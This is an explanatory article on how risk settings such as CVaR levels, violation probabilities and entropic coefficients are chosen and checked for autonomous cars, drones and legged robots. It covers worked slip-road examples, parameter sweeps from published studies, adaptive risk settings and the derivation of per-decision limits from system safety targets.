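# How risk settings are chosen for safety-critical autonomous systems, who should choose them, and how regulators can judge them

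## What a risk-sensitive objective is and which numbers must be set

The planner in a driverless car, drone or walking robot is the software that selects its movements. It predicts the possible outcomes of each available action, assigns each outcome a penalty (small for a delay, very large for a collision) and picks an action by some rule. The usual rule is to minimise the average penalty. A risk-sensitive objective is a rule that gives rare outcomes with large penalties more weight than they have in the average. How much more depends on a few numbers, called risk settings, that somebody has to fix before the machine moves. Choosing them is partly engineering and partly a decision about how much danger other people should bear.

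Suppose a car at the end of a slip road can merge now or wait for a larger gap. Merging has a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and a cost of 100, representing a collision, with probability 0.01. Waiting has a certain cost of 2. The average cost of merging is 1, so a car that minimises average cost merges. A car that minimises the worst-case cost waits, because 2 is less than 100, but it would also wait if the chance of a collision were one in a billion. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) remarks that an autonomous car built never to crash would stay in the garage.

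The developer could keep using the average and assign a higher cost to a collision. The car waits if that cost is above 200. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily becomes "cost function hacking", in which nobody can say what the costs stand for anymore. The developer could instead leave the costs alone and change the risk measure, the rule that turns a distribution of possible costs into one number. The average and the worst case are both risk measures, and robotics papers use several that lie between them.

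### The merge under three rules

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.05 the car looks only at the worst 5% of what might happen when it merges. That 5% consists of the 1% of cases that end in a collision and another 4% that end well, so the average is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0)/5 = 20, ten times the cost of waiting. In general, with C for the random cost and E for the average,

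CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

For the merge, this equals 1/α when α is at least 0.01, and 100 when α is smaller. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average. Waiting is the better choice when the value exceeds 2, which happens when α is below 0.5.

Many papers also give a shorthand, the average cost given that the cost is at least the cutoff where the worst α begins. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of the field by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), presents it as the more intuitive reading. The shorthand is correct for continuous distributions but fails in this example. At α = 0.05 the cutoff is 0, and since every outcome costs at least 0, the shorthand gives the plain average of 1. A car programmed with it would merge at a setting that should make it wait. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) states the shorthand only for continuous distributions.

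A chance constraint instead requires P(unsafe event) ≤ δ, where δ is the violation probability. The planner discards every action that breaks this limit and chooses the remaining action with the lowest average cost. Merging leads to a collision with probability 0.01, so the car merges if δ is 0.01 or more and waits if δ is smaller. Engineers sometimes write the same rule as a limit on value at risk (VaR), the smallest cost that outcomes exceed with probability at most δ. The constraint does not depend on the size of the loss. If a collision cost ten million instead of 100, a δ of 0.02 would still permit the merge, and only the average cost, which the planner still minimises, would make the car wait. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle and reject them where outcomes differ in degree, although collisions also differ in degree.

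The entropic measure is (1/θ)·ln E[exp(θC)], with a risk-aversion coefficient θ. The planner multiplies each cost by θ, takes the exponential, averages, and converts the result back with a logarithm. Since the exponential grows so fast, large costs dominate the average more and more as θ rises, while near θ = 0 the result is the ordinary mean. Merging comes out at

(1/θ)·ln(0.99 + 0.01·exp(100θ)),

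which is 1.70 at θ = 0.01 and 3.10 at θ = 0.02. It passes 2, and the car begins to wait, at θ of about 0.0128.

This is the oldest of the three in robot control, and Akella and colleagues trace it to a 1972 study by Howard and Matheson. It simplifies computation because a planner can work backwards from the end of a task one step at a time. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes it as the only risk measure that can be broken into steps this way. Textbooks often explain it as the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. According to *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), this approximation holds while θ times the variance is small. For the merge, where the variance is 99, the approximation puts the switch at θ ≈ 0.020, more than 50% above the true value. Reading θ as a weight on variance is therefore unreliable for a rare, severe loss, which is the case that matters here.

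### Why the settings do not convert into one another

An α of 0.4, a δ of 0.005 and a θ of 0.02 all make this car wait, but they are not equivalent degrees of caution, as two small changes to the example show. The table gives the values at which the car switches to waiting.

| The car waits if | Original merge | Every cost doubled | Collision ten times rarer and ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
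| α is below | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| δ is below | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| θ is above | 0.0128 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 |

Changing the unit of account can double every cost. A car with θ = 0.01 merges under the old costs (1.70 for merging against 2 for waiting) but waits under the doubled ones (6.19 against 4), though the road is the same. θ is measured in units of one over cost, so its value can't be interpreted without the cost table. *RASR* (2022) states formally that scaling the costs does not scale the risk measure in proportion. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) adds that the parameter is hard to interpret and relates poorly to VaR and CVaR.

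In the last column, the average cost of merging is still 1. The critical α is unchanged, while δ and θ fall to about a tenth. Any conversion between the measures therefore depends on the situation, and a car meets thousands of them. Researchers who want to compare measures have to use judgement to pair the settings. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) pairs α = 0.05 with θ = −0.95 (in a convention where negative values are the cautious ones) as a typical level of risk aversion, and tries both on a stormwater system and a thermal one.

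Designers usually have to set another number besides α, δ or θ. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, scores each command by its average progress minus λ times the CVaR of its risk. Suppose the merging car minimises its average cost plus λ times CVaR, with α fixed at 0.1. The total is then 1 + 10λ for merging and 2 + 2λ for waiting, so the car merges at λ = 0.1 and waits at λ = 0.2. Other planners require the CVaR to stay below a threshold r, which must also be chosen. At α = 0.1 merging has a CVaR of 10, so it is allowed if r = 15 but not if r = 5.

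The number of futures the planner simulates also matters. If it simulates 100, the one-in-a-hundred collision is missing from the sample 37% of the time, and the estimated CVaR is then 0 whatever α is.

Whoever chooses a risk setting must also choose the period it covers. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses safety filters that typically run 20 to 50 times a second, and applies its probability limit to the next step. At 20 steps a second, the limit applies separately to each of 72,000 steps in an hour. Applying the same limit to the hour as a whole would be far stricter.

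Applying CVaR to a whole trip can lead to contradictory judgments of the same plan at different times. Majumdar and Pavone give a two-stage example with α = 2/3 in which a plan fails the test at the start but passes it in both of the states that the robot can reach one step later. They recommend applying CVaR at each step to the result from the next step, which removes the contradiction. They concede that this makes the final figure harder to interpret, because it is no longer the average over the worst share of whole trips.

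### What "confidence level 0.95" can mean

Two engineers who both use CVaR may choose the same confidence level and mean opposite things by it. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, train a four-legged robot and call α the "confidence level", where α near 0 is cautious and α near 1 is risk-neutral. In a paper about cars from the same month, Chang and colleagues also use the term "confidence level", but they label it ε and average over the worst 1 − ε of outcomes. A confidence level of 0.95 is therefore almost risk-neutral in the first paper and strongly risk-averse in the second. In the merge example, the quadruped convention gives a CVaR of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the car goes, while the car paper's convention gives 1/0.05, or 20, so it waits.

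Both papers are internally consistent, but others are not. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, define CVaR over the worst α of returns, then estimate it from samples with a formula that averages the worst 1 − α. They report that α = 0.1 gave the best results on a simulated running robot. That setting is very cautious under the definition but nearly neutral under the estimator. The training algorithm uses the estimator, so the second reading is probably right. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, call a level of 0.5 risk-neutral, but at that level their own formula averages the worse half of the outcomes. The survey by Akella and colleagues defines small levels as the cautious ones, but its case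 study on lane-keeping appears to use the opposite convention, with levels of 0.95 and 0.85. Majumdar and Pavone give a formula that averages the worst α, but describe it as averaging the worst 1 − α.

The sign convention for the entropic coefficient also varies between papers. In *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, larger positive values are more cautious, while *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses rewards and treats negative values as cautious. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* also treats negative values as cautious, but applies its formula to costs. Its formula includes an extra factor of two, so its θ = −0.02 corresponds to 0.01 in the form given above.

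Apart from the slips, the mathematics is sound, and specialists can usually work out what a paper means from its formulas. A regulator reading "CVaR, level 0.9" in a document has no formula to check. One clause would be enough, such as the statement in *RCSP* that α is the tail fraction. A developer could also give the measure's value for a small worked example such as the merge, because the two possible values, 1.05 and 20, are hard to confuse. From here on, α is always the tail fraction, and a smaller α is more cautious. Figures from papers with the opposite convention are converted, and "confidence" refers only to tests.

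### What the axioms settle

Some of these measures may be unreasonable, and logic could rule them out. To attempt this, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to satisfy it that the costs of operation are covered before the robot may operate. The robot's risk is the size of the deposit. They then ask what any sensible agency would insist on when setting the deposit, and arrive at six axioms.

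| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit | Common measures that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger | Mean-variance |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost | None |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit | Entropic, mean-variance |
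| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no larger deposit than the two apart | VaR, entropic, mean-variance |
| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits add up | Entropic, mean-variance, standard semi-deviation |
| Law invariance | Equal distributions of cost mean equal deposits | None |

CVaR, the average and the worst case satisfy all six. (Majumdar and Pavone's own table credits mean-variance, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, with law invariance alone. It satisfies translation invariance as well, since adding a constant shifts the mean and leaves the variance as it was.)

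Their counterexamples show how mean-variance and VaR can favor the worse option. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse. Yet with the variance multiple set to 1, mean-variance gives the first a score of 3.75 and the second a score of 3.44. A robot that minimizes this score picks the second because its costs are less spread out. VaR can make a more serious error: at a level of 0.3, it ranks a gamble with a 20% chance of losing ten billion ahead of one that never costs more than 3, because the ten billion lies beyond the cutoff.

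The merge example shows that VaR is not subadditive. At a level of 0.015, the deposit under VaR is zero for a car with a 1% chance of a collision. Two such cars, if their collisions are independent, have a 1.99% chance of at least one collision, so the deposit for the pair is 100. A chance constraint has the same defect, because a fleet can violate it even when each vehicle satisfies it.

How far to trust the axioms is debatable. They all assume that costs are in money, but many planners use costs such as closeness to an obstacle, for which a deposit makes no sense. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether the two axioms about combining costs apply to low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright and its gaze on a target with the same movement. One could also argue that the entropic measure's dependence on units does no harm if the cost table is fixed and published.

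But suppose one accepts all six. A theorem that Majumdar and Pavone take from mathematical finance says that the measures that satisfy them are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different values of α. That narrows the form a good deal. It leaves the level untouched. Put all the weight on α = 0.8 and merging costs 1.25, so the car goes. Split the weight equally between α = 1 and α = 0.05 and merging costs 10.5, so it waits. Both agencies are perfectly rational by the axioms, as are the one that looks only at the average and the one that looks only at the worst case. The choice among them, as Majumdar and Pavone put it, depends on the agency's attitude to risk. (The same mathematics lets one read α as an allowance for error in the planner's probabilities, which gives a different reason for picking a value but does not pick one either.)

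Financial regulation offers a precedent for choosing a risk measure officially. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to have banks assess market risk with CVaR instead of VaR. Majumdar and Pavone cite this change and can imagine officially approved risk measures for robots. Such a rule would do little to determine how safe a robot must be unless it also set a level for the measure.

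### Setting, acceptance criterion and confidence in a test

A small α makes a planner cautious about the outcomes it predicts, but it doesn't show that the whole vehicle is safe enough. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has added backup brakes, speed limits and every other protection. An acceptance criterion is the level or condition that residual risk must meet before release, such as a maximum number of serious injuries per million kilometres; laws and standards have their own versions. The criterion applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A car that meets the criterion on a dry motorway may not meet it in snow. The developer uses a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, to argue that the system meets the criterion.

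The risk setting is one part of that argument, and it is only loosely linked to the accident rate, which may be higher or lower than the setting suggests. If the camera misses a motorcycle, the planner's distribution of costs includes no collision with it, and the car will not wait for it, however small α is. A predicted collision may also never happen, because the driver behind brakes. Actual collisions must still be rare. A car that merged ten times a day with a true collision probability of 0.01 per merge would crash every ten days on average. Chang and colleagues report that in their hardest simulated case, with pedestrian positions uncertain by 5 metres, 94 to 96% of 300 runs ended without a collision. That figure describes the whole controller in that scenario, and nobody could have worked it out from the ε inside the filter.

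The statistical confidence of a test is a separate quantity that measures how strongly the test supports an estimate. Akella and colleagues describe a trial in which a four-legged robot crossed a small area with randomly placed obstacles 50 times and stayed safe every time. They conclude, with about 99.5% confidence, that it will stay safe with a probability of at least 90%. If its probability of failure were above 10%, the probability of 50 safe runs in a row would be below 0.9 to the power of 50, or roughly 0.005. The 90% is a lower bound on the robot's safety, and the 99.5% measures the strength of the evidence for that bound. The same 50 runs would also support a claim of 95% safety, but with only 92% confidence. More safe runs would raise the confidence without making the robot any safer. These conclusions assume, as emphasized in the survey, that the test runs come from the same distribution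 as the conditions the claim covers.

So "95%" in a developer's file could mean that the planner averages over its worst 5% of outcomes (or its worst 95%, in the other convention), that the vehicle avoids collisions in 95% of runs, or that a test would catch a deficient vehicle 95% of the time. A high value for one of these measures is not evidence that the others are high.

In the slip-road example, the car goes if α is 0.6 and waits if it is 0.4, and both values are consistent with the formulas and axioms. The developer therefore needs another basis for choosing α. It also has to be settled who is entitled to make that choice, since the people at risk include drivers in the next lane who did not buy the car, and how an outsider with documentation and a test track could check that the value is good enough.

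## Choosing the setting by trial, before and during operation

Robotics researchers usually choose α by experiment. They train or configure the system at several values of α, run each version through the same simulated situations, and plot the number of failures against speed or completed tasks, and then someone picks a point on the curve. The method takes little effort and does not require a theory of how much danger is acceptable. But it assumes that the simulated situations resemble the ones the machine will meet, that there are enough runs to tell the settings apart, and that whoever picks the point knows how much performance is worth giving up to avoid a failure.

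### A sweep on the slip road

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, ran a sweep of this kind on merging cars in simulation. The other vehicles yield, ignore the car or accelerate at random. A neural network controls the car's acceleration and takes α as an input, along with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. For each of 5,000 training episodes, the program draws an α between 0.01 and 1 and uses it for the whole episode. One network therefore learns the whole range, so a developer can sweep α without retraining. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision and the share that ended in a completed merge, first in the traffic the network trained on and then across six variants with faster or denser traffic.

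| α | Training traffic: collided / completed | Changed traffic: collided / completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% / 100% | 0–1% / 1–7% |
| 0.1 | 0% / 100% | 0–1% / 5–11% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 100% | 0–1% / 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0% / 100% | 0–2% / 70–94% |
| 1.0 | 8% / 92% | 8–18% / 76–92% |

A developer who saw only the middle column would find no difference between 0.02 and 0.6, and could reasonably choose 0.02 because the extra caution seems to have no drawback. In the changed traffic, a car set to 0.02 hardly ever collides or merges. Tang and colleagues write that their cautious policies keep a high success rate in unfamiliar traffic, but that holds for their left-turn task and not for this one. An ordinary risk-neutral method they tested for comparison collided in 1 to 5% of merges in the changed traffic and completed all the rest.

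The α values in the table may also be mislabelled. To calculate CVaR quickly, Tang and colleagues assume that the total reward follows a normal distribution, and subtract a multiple of its standard deviation from its mean. The correct multiple is 2.42 for the worst 2% of outcomes (α = 0.02) and 0 for all outcomes (α = 1). Their printed formula is φ(α)/Φ(α), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. It gives 0.79 at α = 0.02 and 0.29 at α = 1, which are the correct multiples for the worst 51% and the worst 84%. If the code follows the formula, the car labelled 0.02 was planning for the worst 51% of its outcomes. The sweep would still be usable, because the developer chooses a behaviour from the table and uses α only to identify it. The mislabelling would matter if someone used 0.02 in another vehicle or quoted it to a regulator.

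### How many runs it takes

A car that completes 100 trials without a collision could still have a true collision rate of almost 3% (at 95% confidence), which is far too high for a manoeuvre it performs several times a day. In small trials, chance alone can also make settings appear to differ when they don't.

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) tested an agent that crosses a small grid past a strip of lava while the wind sometimes turns it off course. They worked out the agent's values for a light south wind, then varied α in steps of 0.1 and ran 100 episodes at each α under other winds. The failure rate ranged from 4% at the best α to 7% at the worst in a strong south wind, from 22% to 33% in a light north wind, and from 34% to 49% in a light east wind. The best α was 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, according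 to their table (the text swaps the last two). They see no pattern in these values, and conclude that choosing α correctly is a major factor in preventing failures but that users will not easily identify the correct value, even in so simple an environment.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from these numbers. Even if α had no effect, testing ten settings with 100 independent episodes each would produce an average gap between the best and worst settings of about 14 percentage points at a failure rate of 27%, and about 15 points at 44%. Schubert and colleagues observed gaps of 11 and 15 points. The best-performing values of α may show no pattern because they came out best by chance.

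Road collisions are much rarer than falls into lava, so a sweep for a car needs far more runs. To distinguish a setting that causes one collision in 10,000 merges from a setting that causes two, a developer needs roughly 235,000 merges at each setting (for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A simulator can supply that many merges but a test track can't, so in practice the reliability of the choice depends on how closely the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

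### What other sweeps have found

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tested their method, SIRSA, on a simulated robot arm that must insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box fits only small pegs, while the farther one fits them all. SIRSA estimates what it can about the task from the first few movements and applies CVaR to what remains uncertain. The researchers tried α at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, with ten training runs each, plotted average and worst-case returns, and judged 0.5 the best. They explain that lower values can make the robot too conservative.

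In the same paper, Xie and colleagues ran the rival risk-sensitive methods at all four values and put the best performer in the main comparison. This favors the rivals, but a developer who did the same with a product would overstate its quality, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. The developer can avoid this by choosing α on one set of situations and reporting its performance on another.

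In a larger sweep by Zeng and Dixit, using the four-legged robot from the last section, the best value of α depended heavily on the conditions. They trained policies at α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, plus a risk-neutral one, with ten training runs each, and tested every policy in 1,000 parallel simulations in each of eight altered environments. Smaller values did better when the robot had drifting sensor noise, delayed commands, rough ground or random pushes. In two of those four environments, the policy at 0.05 had nearly twice the average and tail reward of the risk-neutral policy. The best value was 0.25 with altered friction and with stale observations. The risk-neutral policy did best on a 20-degree slope and with altered motor gains.

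Sweeps from 2026 mostly find the same trade-off. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 at simulated junctions without traffic lights, and found that extreme caution reduced efficiency while neutrality led to more safety violations. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that drones survived most often, at 97.6%, under the most cautious setting (an α of 0.1, after conversion), but that this setting also used a lot of energy and received the lowest combined score. The system has flown on real quadrotors, 15 indoors and 4 outdoors, but the survival rates come from simulation. Whether 0.1 is the best or the worst value for these drones depends on how much energy a lost drone is worth, which flight tests can't measure.

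The exact risk setting sometimes matters little. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) reports a nearly constant tail cost of about 20 at every α from 0.01 to 0.5 in a simulated laser-tag task. The risk-neutral planner's cost averaged 14.6 over all outcomes but 167.1 over the worst 1%. Being cautious therefore mattered much more than the exact degree of caution. When a sweep shows so little variation, a developer doesn't need to tune α precisely. However, the planner represented its uncertainty with 200 samples, so at α = 0.01 it had only about two of them to average over.

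Tuning on too few situations can fail altogether. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) includes an underwater robot whose single caution threshold the developers tuned by a line search on one instance of the task. In tests, the threshold made average performance much worse and did not make the worst outcomes any less severe.

Even after a large and realistic sweep, the developer must pick a point on the curve. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares four trajectories for a car and finds that the best one depends on the risk measure and the accepted level of risk, as in the merge example.

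### Why a more cautious setting can do worse

The cars that never merged were following their instructions. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues a collision earns −50, a completed merge earns between 10 and 60 depending on how long it takes, and a car that is still waiting when time runs out earns 0. Take 30 as the reward for a typical merge, and let p be the probability of a collision. For small p, the exact CVaR of trying to merge is

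(−50p + 30(α − p)) / α.

This is better than the 0 for waiting only if p is below 0.375α. At α = 1 the car goes unless the chance of a collision exceeds 37.5%, which is reckless. At α = 0.02 it goes only if the chance is below 0.75%. In fast, dense traffic such a gap may never appear, and the car then waits for the whole trial. The problem is the score of 0 for waiting, because a car standing at the end of a slip road gets no penalty for delaying its passengers or the queue behind it. Tang and colleagues also raised the collision penalty to 1,000, and the resulting cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

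A second cause is a training problem that Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard training method for CVaR runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α of them, and adjusts the policy to improve those. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, it learns from the worst 20 and discards the other 380, including any that show the policy has already found a good strategy.

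The example is a simulated maze with a short path and a long one. On the short path, the agent has a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and is the better choice under CVaR at α = 0.05. During standard training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of those were among the worst 5%. The worst 5% were mostly episodes in which the agent wandered until time ran out and scored exactly −32. Because these episodes all had the same score, the method had no basis for encouraging one action over another, so it made no adjustment and the agent stopped improving.

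Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Suppose a share β of all episodes have the same lowest score, and β is larger than α. The probability that training escapes within n steps is then at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the number of episodes in a batch. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million steps, it is below one in ten million. A smaller α widens the gap between β and α, and so makes the trap harder to escape.

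Their remedy, CeSoR, begins training at α = 1 and lowers it gradually, reaching the target after 80% of the steps. It also generates more episodes with difficult conditions, such as a guard on duty. Both parts are necessary, because with the gradual schedule alone the agent learned the short path. They also tested CeSoR, at α = 0.01, on a simulated car that follows an erratic driver. The standard method did worse than a risk-neutral one even on CVaR, the quantity it was supposed to improve. CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral car had.

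A bad result at a small α can therefore come from the training algorithm, in which case a better algorithm would remove it. A developer who sees performance collapse at 0.05 and settles on 0.25 may have drawn the wrong lesson. (Zeng and Dixit avoid part of the problem by maximising the average reward subject to a limit on CVaR, so that good episodes also contribute to learning.)

### Settings that change during operation

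If the best α depends on the wind or the ground, the machine could adjust α during operation. Tang and colleagues' network takes α as an input, so α can change at any moment, but they left selecting it automatically to future work.

Schubert and colleagues' rule, Automatic Risk Adaptation, adjusts the risk setting α during operation according to how unfamiliar the current situation is. It uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output in the situations that occur in training. The second network predicts less accurately in situations the agent has rarely met, so its error u, divided by its running average, measures novelty. The agent sets α = exp(−u) at every step. In a familiar situation u is near 0 and α is near 1, which is risk-neutral. As u grows, α falls and the agent becomes more cautious.

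They tested this only in simulation, on walking robots, with five training runs for each method. For a four-legged "ant" whose weight and foot friction varied by up to 20%, the adaptive agent's final reward was at least 14% higher than that of the neutral agent and of agents with α fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. On a one-legged hopper the advantage was slight. A fixed α of 0.75 worked poorly for the ant and well for the hopper, while 0.25 did the reverse. On a two-legged walker crossing obstacles, the adaptive agent eventually failed about four times less often than the neutral one and up to seven times less often than the fixed ones, although two of the fixed settings earned more reward.

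The rule removes the choice of α, but someone still has to choose the formula. Schubert and colleagues compared theirs with two others. With either alternative, performance on the ant with varying weight and friction hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps. They attribute the success of their formula, exp(−u), to its sensitivity to small errors, but the formulas don't support that explanation.

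| Novelty u | α = exp(−u) | α = 1 − u | α = 1 − u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1 | −3 |

For small errors the first two are almost identical, and 1 − u is always at least as cautious. The likelier explanation, shown in the lower rows, is that both alternatives reach zero at 1, and α has no meaning below zero. An error divided by its own running average should be around 1 in an ordinary situation.

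Novelty is also an imperfect sign of danger. With this rule, the car on the slip road would wait only when u exceeds 0.69, where α falls below 0.5. It would merge on a slip road it has used a thousand times, even though the chance of a collision is still one in a hundred. Schubert and colleagues argue that an agent learns to avoid failures, so the states near them stay unfamiliar. That is plausible for an agent learning not to fall over, but less so for traffic, where a dangerous gap can look like any other.

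Zeng and Dixit adapt to results instead. Their robot carries several finished policies and selects among them with a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. It tries each policy once, then repeatedly runs the one with the highest score

m + √(2vL/N) + 3RL/N,

where m is the policy's average reward so far, v the variance of that reward, N the number of times it has run, R the range of possible rewards, and L a term that grows slowly with time. (The printed formula lacks its plus signs.) The last two terms are large for a policy that has run only a few times, so each gets a fair trial before the algorithm drops it.

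These tests used a physical Unitree Go2 robot. They compared α = 0.05, α = 0.25 and a neutral policy, and the table lists the figures in that order.

| Ground | Success rate | Reward per second | Bandit's choice after about two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.05, 1.31, 1.35 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Ramp | 55%, 70%, 30% | 0.95, 1.32, 1.18 | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Turf over hidden cones | 85%, 60%, 55% | 1.01, 1.14, 1.09 | 0%, 53%, 47% |

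On the floor and the ramp, the algorithm found the policy with the highest reward, which also succeeded at least as often as the others. On the turf, where success meant staying upright for 80 seconds, it discarded the policy that stayed upright most often, which walked slowly and earned less reward. This happened because, as Zeng and Dixit acknowledge, the bandit uses the reward from training, which doesn't account for the risk of the run or favour a safer policy with a lower reward. They also assume that average rewards stay stable while the algorithm learns, which fails if the ground keeps changing. The success rates need some caution because the paper gives 15 trials for each, but rates of 55%, 70% and 85% are impossible with that number, though they would fit 20.

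A robot on turf can try a bad policy and learn that it is bad without doing much harm. A car running the same experiment could hurt other people, and it would learn almost nothing about collisions, which are too rare to appear in two minutes of driving.

The program can also learn during training how to adjust its risk setting. *DiffCVaR* (2026) describes a robot that moves through crowds using a network that outputs a risk level and a safety margin along with each movement. The robot succeeded less often each time the developers removed an adaptive part, and among 30 obstacles the full system succeeded 2.08 times as often as plain reinforcement learning. With this approach, the training reward determines how much caution the network learns.

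### The cost of too much caution on the road

At α = 0.05, the robot on the turf sometimes caught a foot in a hidden cone and stopped advancing, although its command was to walk at full speed. It stayed upright, so the stop did no harm. Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem in traffic, where safety filters with fixed, conservative limits can make vehicles brake too early and yield too much at junctions.

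Incidents involving driverless taxis show that a stopped car can endanger people, including people who are waiting for an ambulance. In June 2022 several cars operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped together in San Francisco and blocked a street for a couple of hours. In 2023 the city's fire department complained that driverless taxis had got in the way of its crews dozens of times. In many of the collisions that companies have reported in California, a human driver ran into the back of an automated car. Nobody can infer the cars' risk settings from these incidents, because a lost data connection or a misread scene can stop a car just as a cautious planner can, and a driver who hits a stationary car may not have been looking.

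Under UN guidance, automated driving systems should avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic. The word "unreasonable" sets no numerical limit, but the guidance rules out a sweep that counts only collisions. Developers would have to record blocked lanes, delayed emergency vehicles and rear-end collisions as failures, and use a simulator that can produce them. Vehicles in Tang and colleagues' simulator automatically slow down for the one in front, so the simulator probably produces few rear-end collisions and makes hesitation look safer than it is.

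### What an adaptive setting leaves fixed

Someone still chooses numbers when α adjusts automatically. The table includes Chang and colleagues' safety filter for cars, in the version titled *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The filter varies how much risk it allows at each step.

| System | What changes in operation | What the developer fixed |
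|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | α at each step | The formula exp(−u) and the measure of novelty |
| Zeng and Dixit | Which policy runs | The three policies and the reward that ranks them |
| Li and colleagues | Strictness of the safety filter | α, and the link from uncertainty to strictness |
| *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework* | Risk admitted at each step | The tail fraction, the penalty on admitted risk and its cap |

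The range limits what adaptation can achieve. For example, a car that can vary α only between 0.6 and 1 merges on the slip road at every setting, so adaptation doesn't change that decision. The update rule determines how fast and how far the setting moves within the range. The ant's failure under two of the three formulas shows that a poor rule can cancel the benefit of adapting, so an assessor has to examine the rule as well as the current value.

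The trigger is the signal that changes the setting. It can be novelty, recent reward, the distance to an obstacle, or a passenger's choice of driving style. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) observes that adaptive methods rely on predefined mappings from such signals to a risk level, and that the signals may be incomplete when the robot cannot see everything. For example, a rule that reacts to the distance to the nearest obstacle will not lower α for a cyclist hidden behind a van. The paper instead proposes evaluating each action under a set of possible risk preferences, which leaves the developer to decide how large the set should be.

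## Deriving the setting from a safety target for the whole system

A sweep shows how collisions and delays vary with the setting, but not how many collisions are tolerable. A developer can instead start with a tolerable rate of harm for the whole vehicle and work down to the setting. The developer divides a limit on harm per hour by the probability that an unsafe event causes that harm, then splits the result among the decisions the planner makes in an hour. This gives a violation probability δ for each decision. The assumptions behind this calculation can change δ by a factor of a thousand or more.

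### From deaths per hour to δ

Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, that one collision in 100 is fatal, and that the planner makes ten decisions a second.

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 0.01 deaths per collision = 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour

10 decisions per second × 3,600 seconds = 36,000 decisions per hour

10⁻⁵ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision

The last line relies on the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the shares add up to 10⁻⁵, the hourly limit holds whether or not the events are independent. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects δ.

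| Assumption | Alternative | δ |
|---|---|---|
| One collision in 100 is fatal | One in 1,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Ten decisions a second | Fifty a second | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Planning errors may use the whole allowance | Faults in sensors, brakes and software take 90% of it | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
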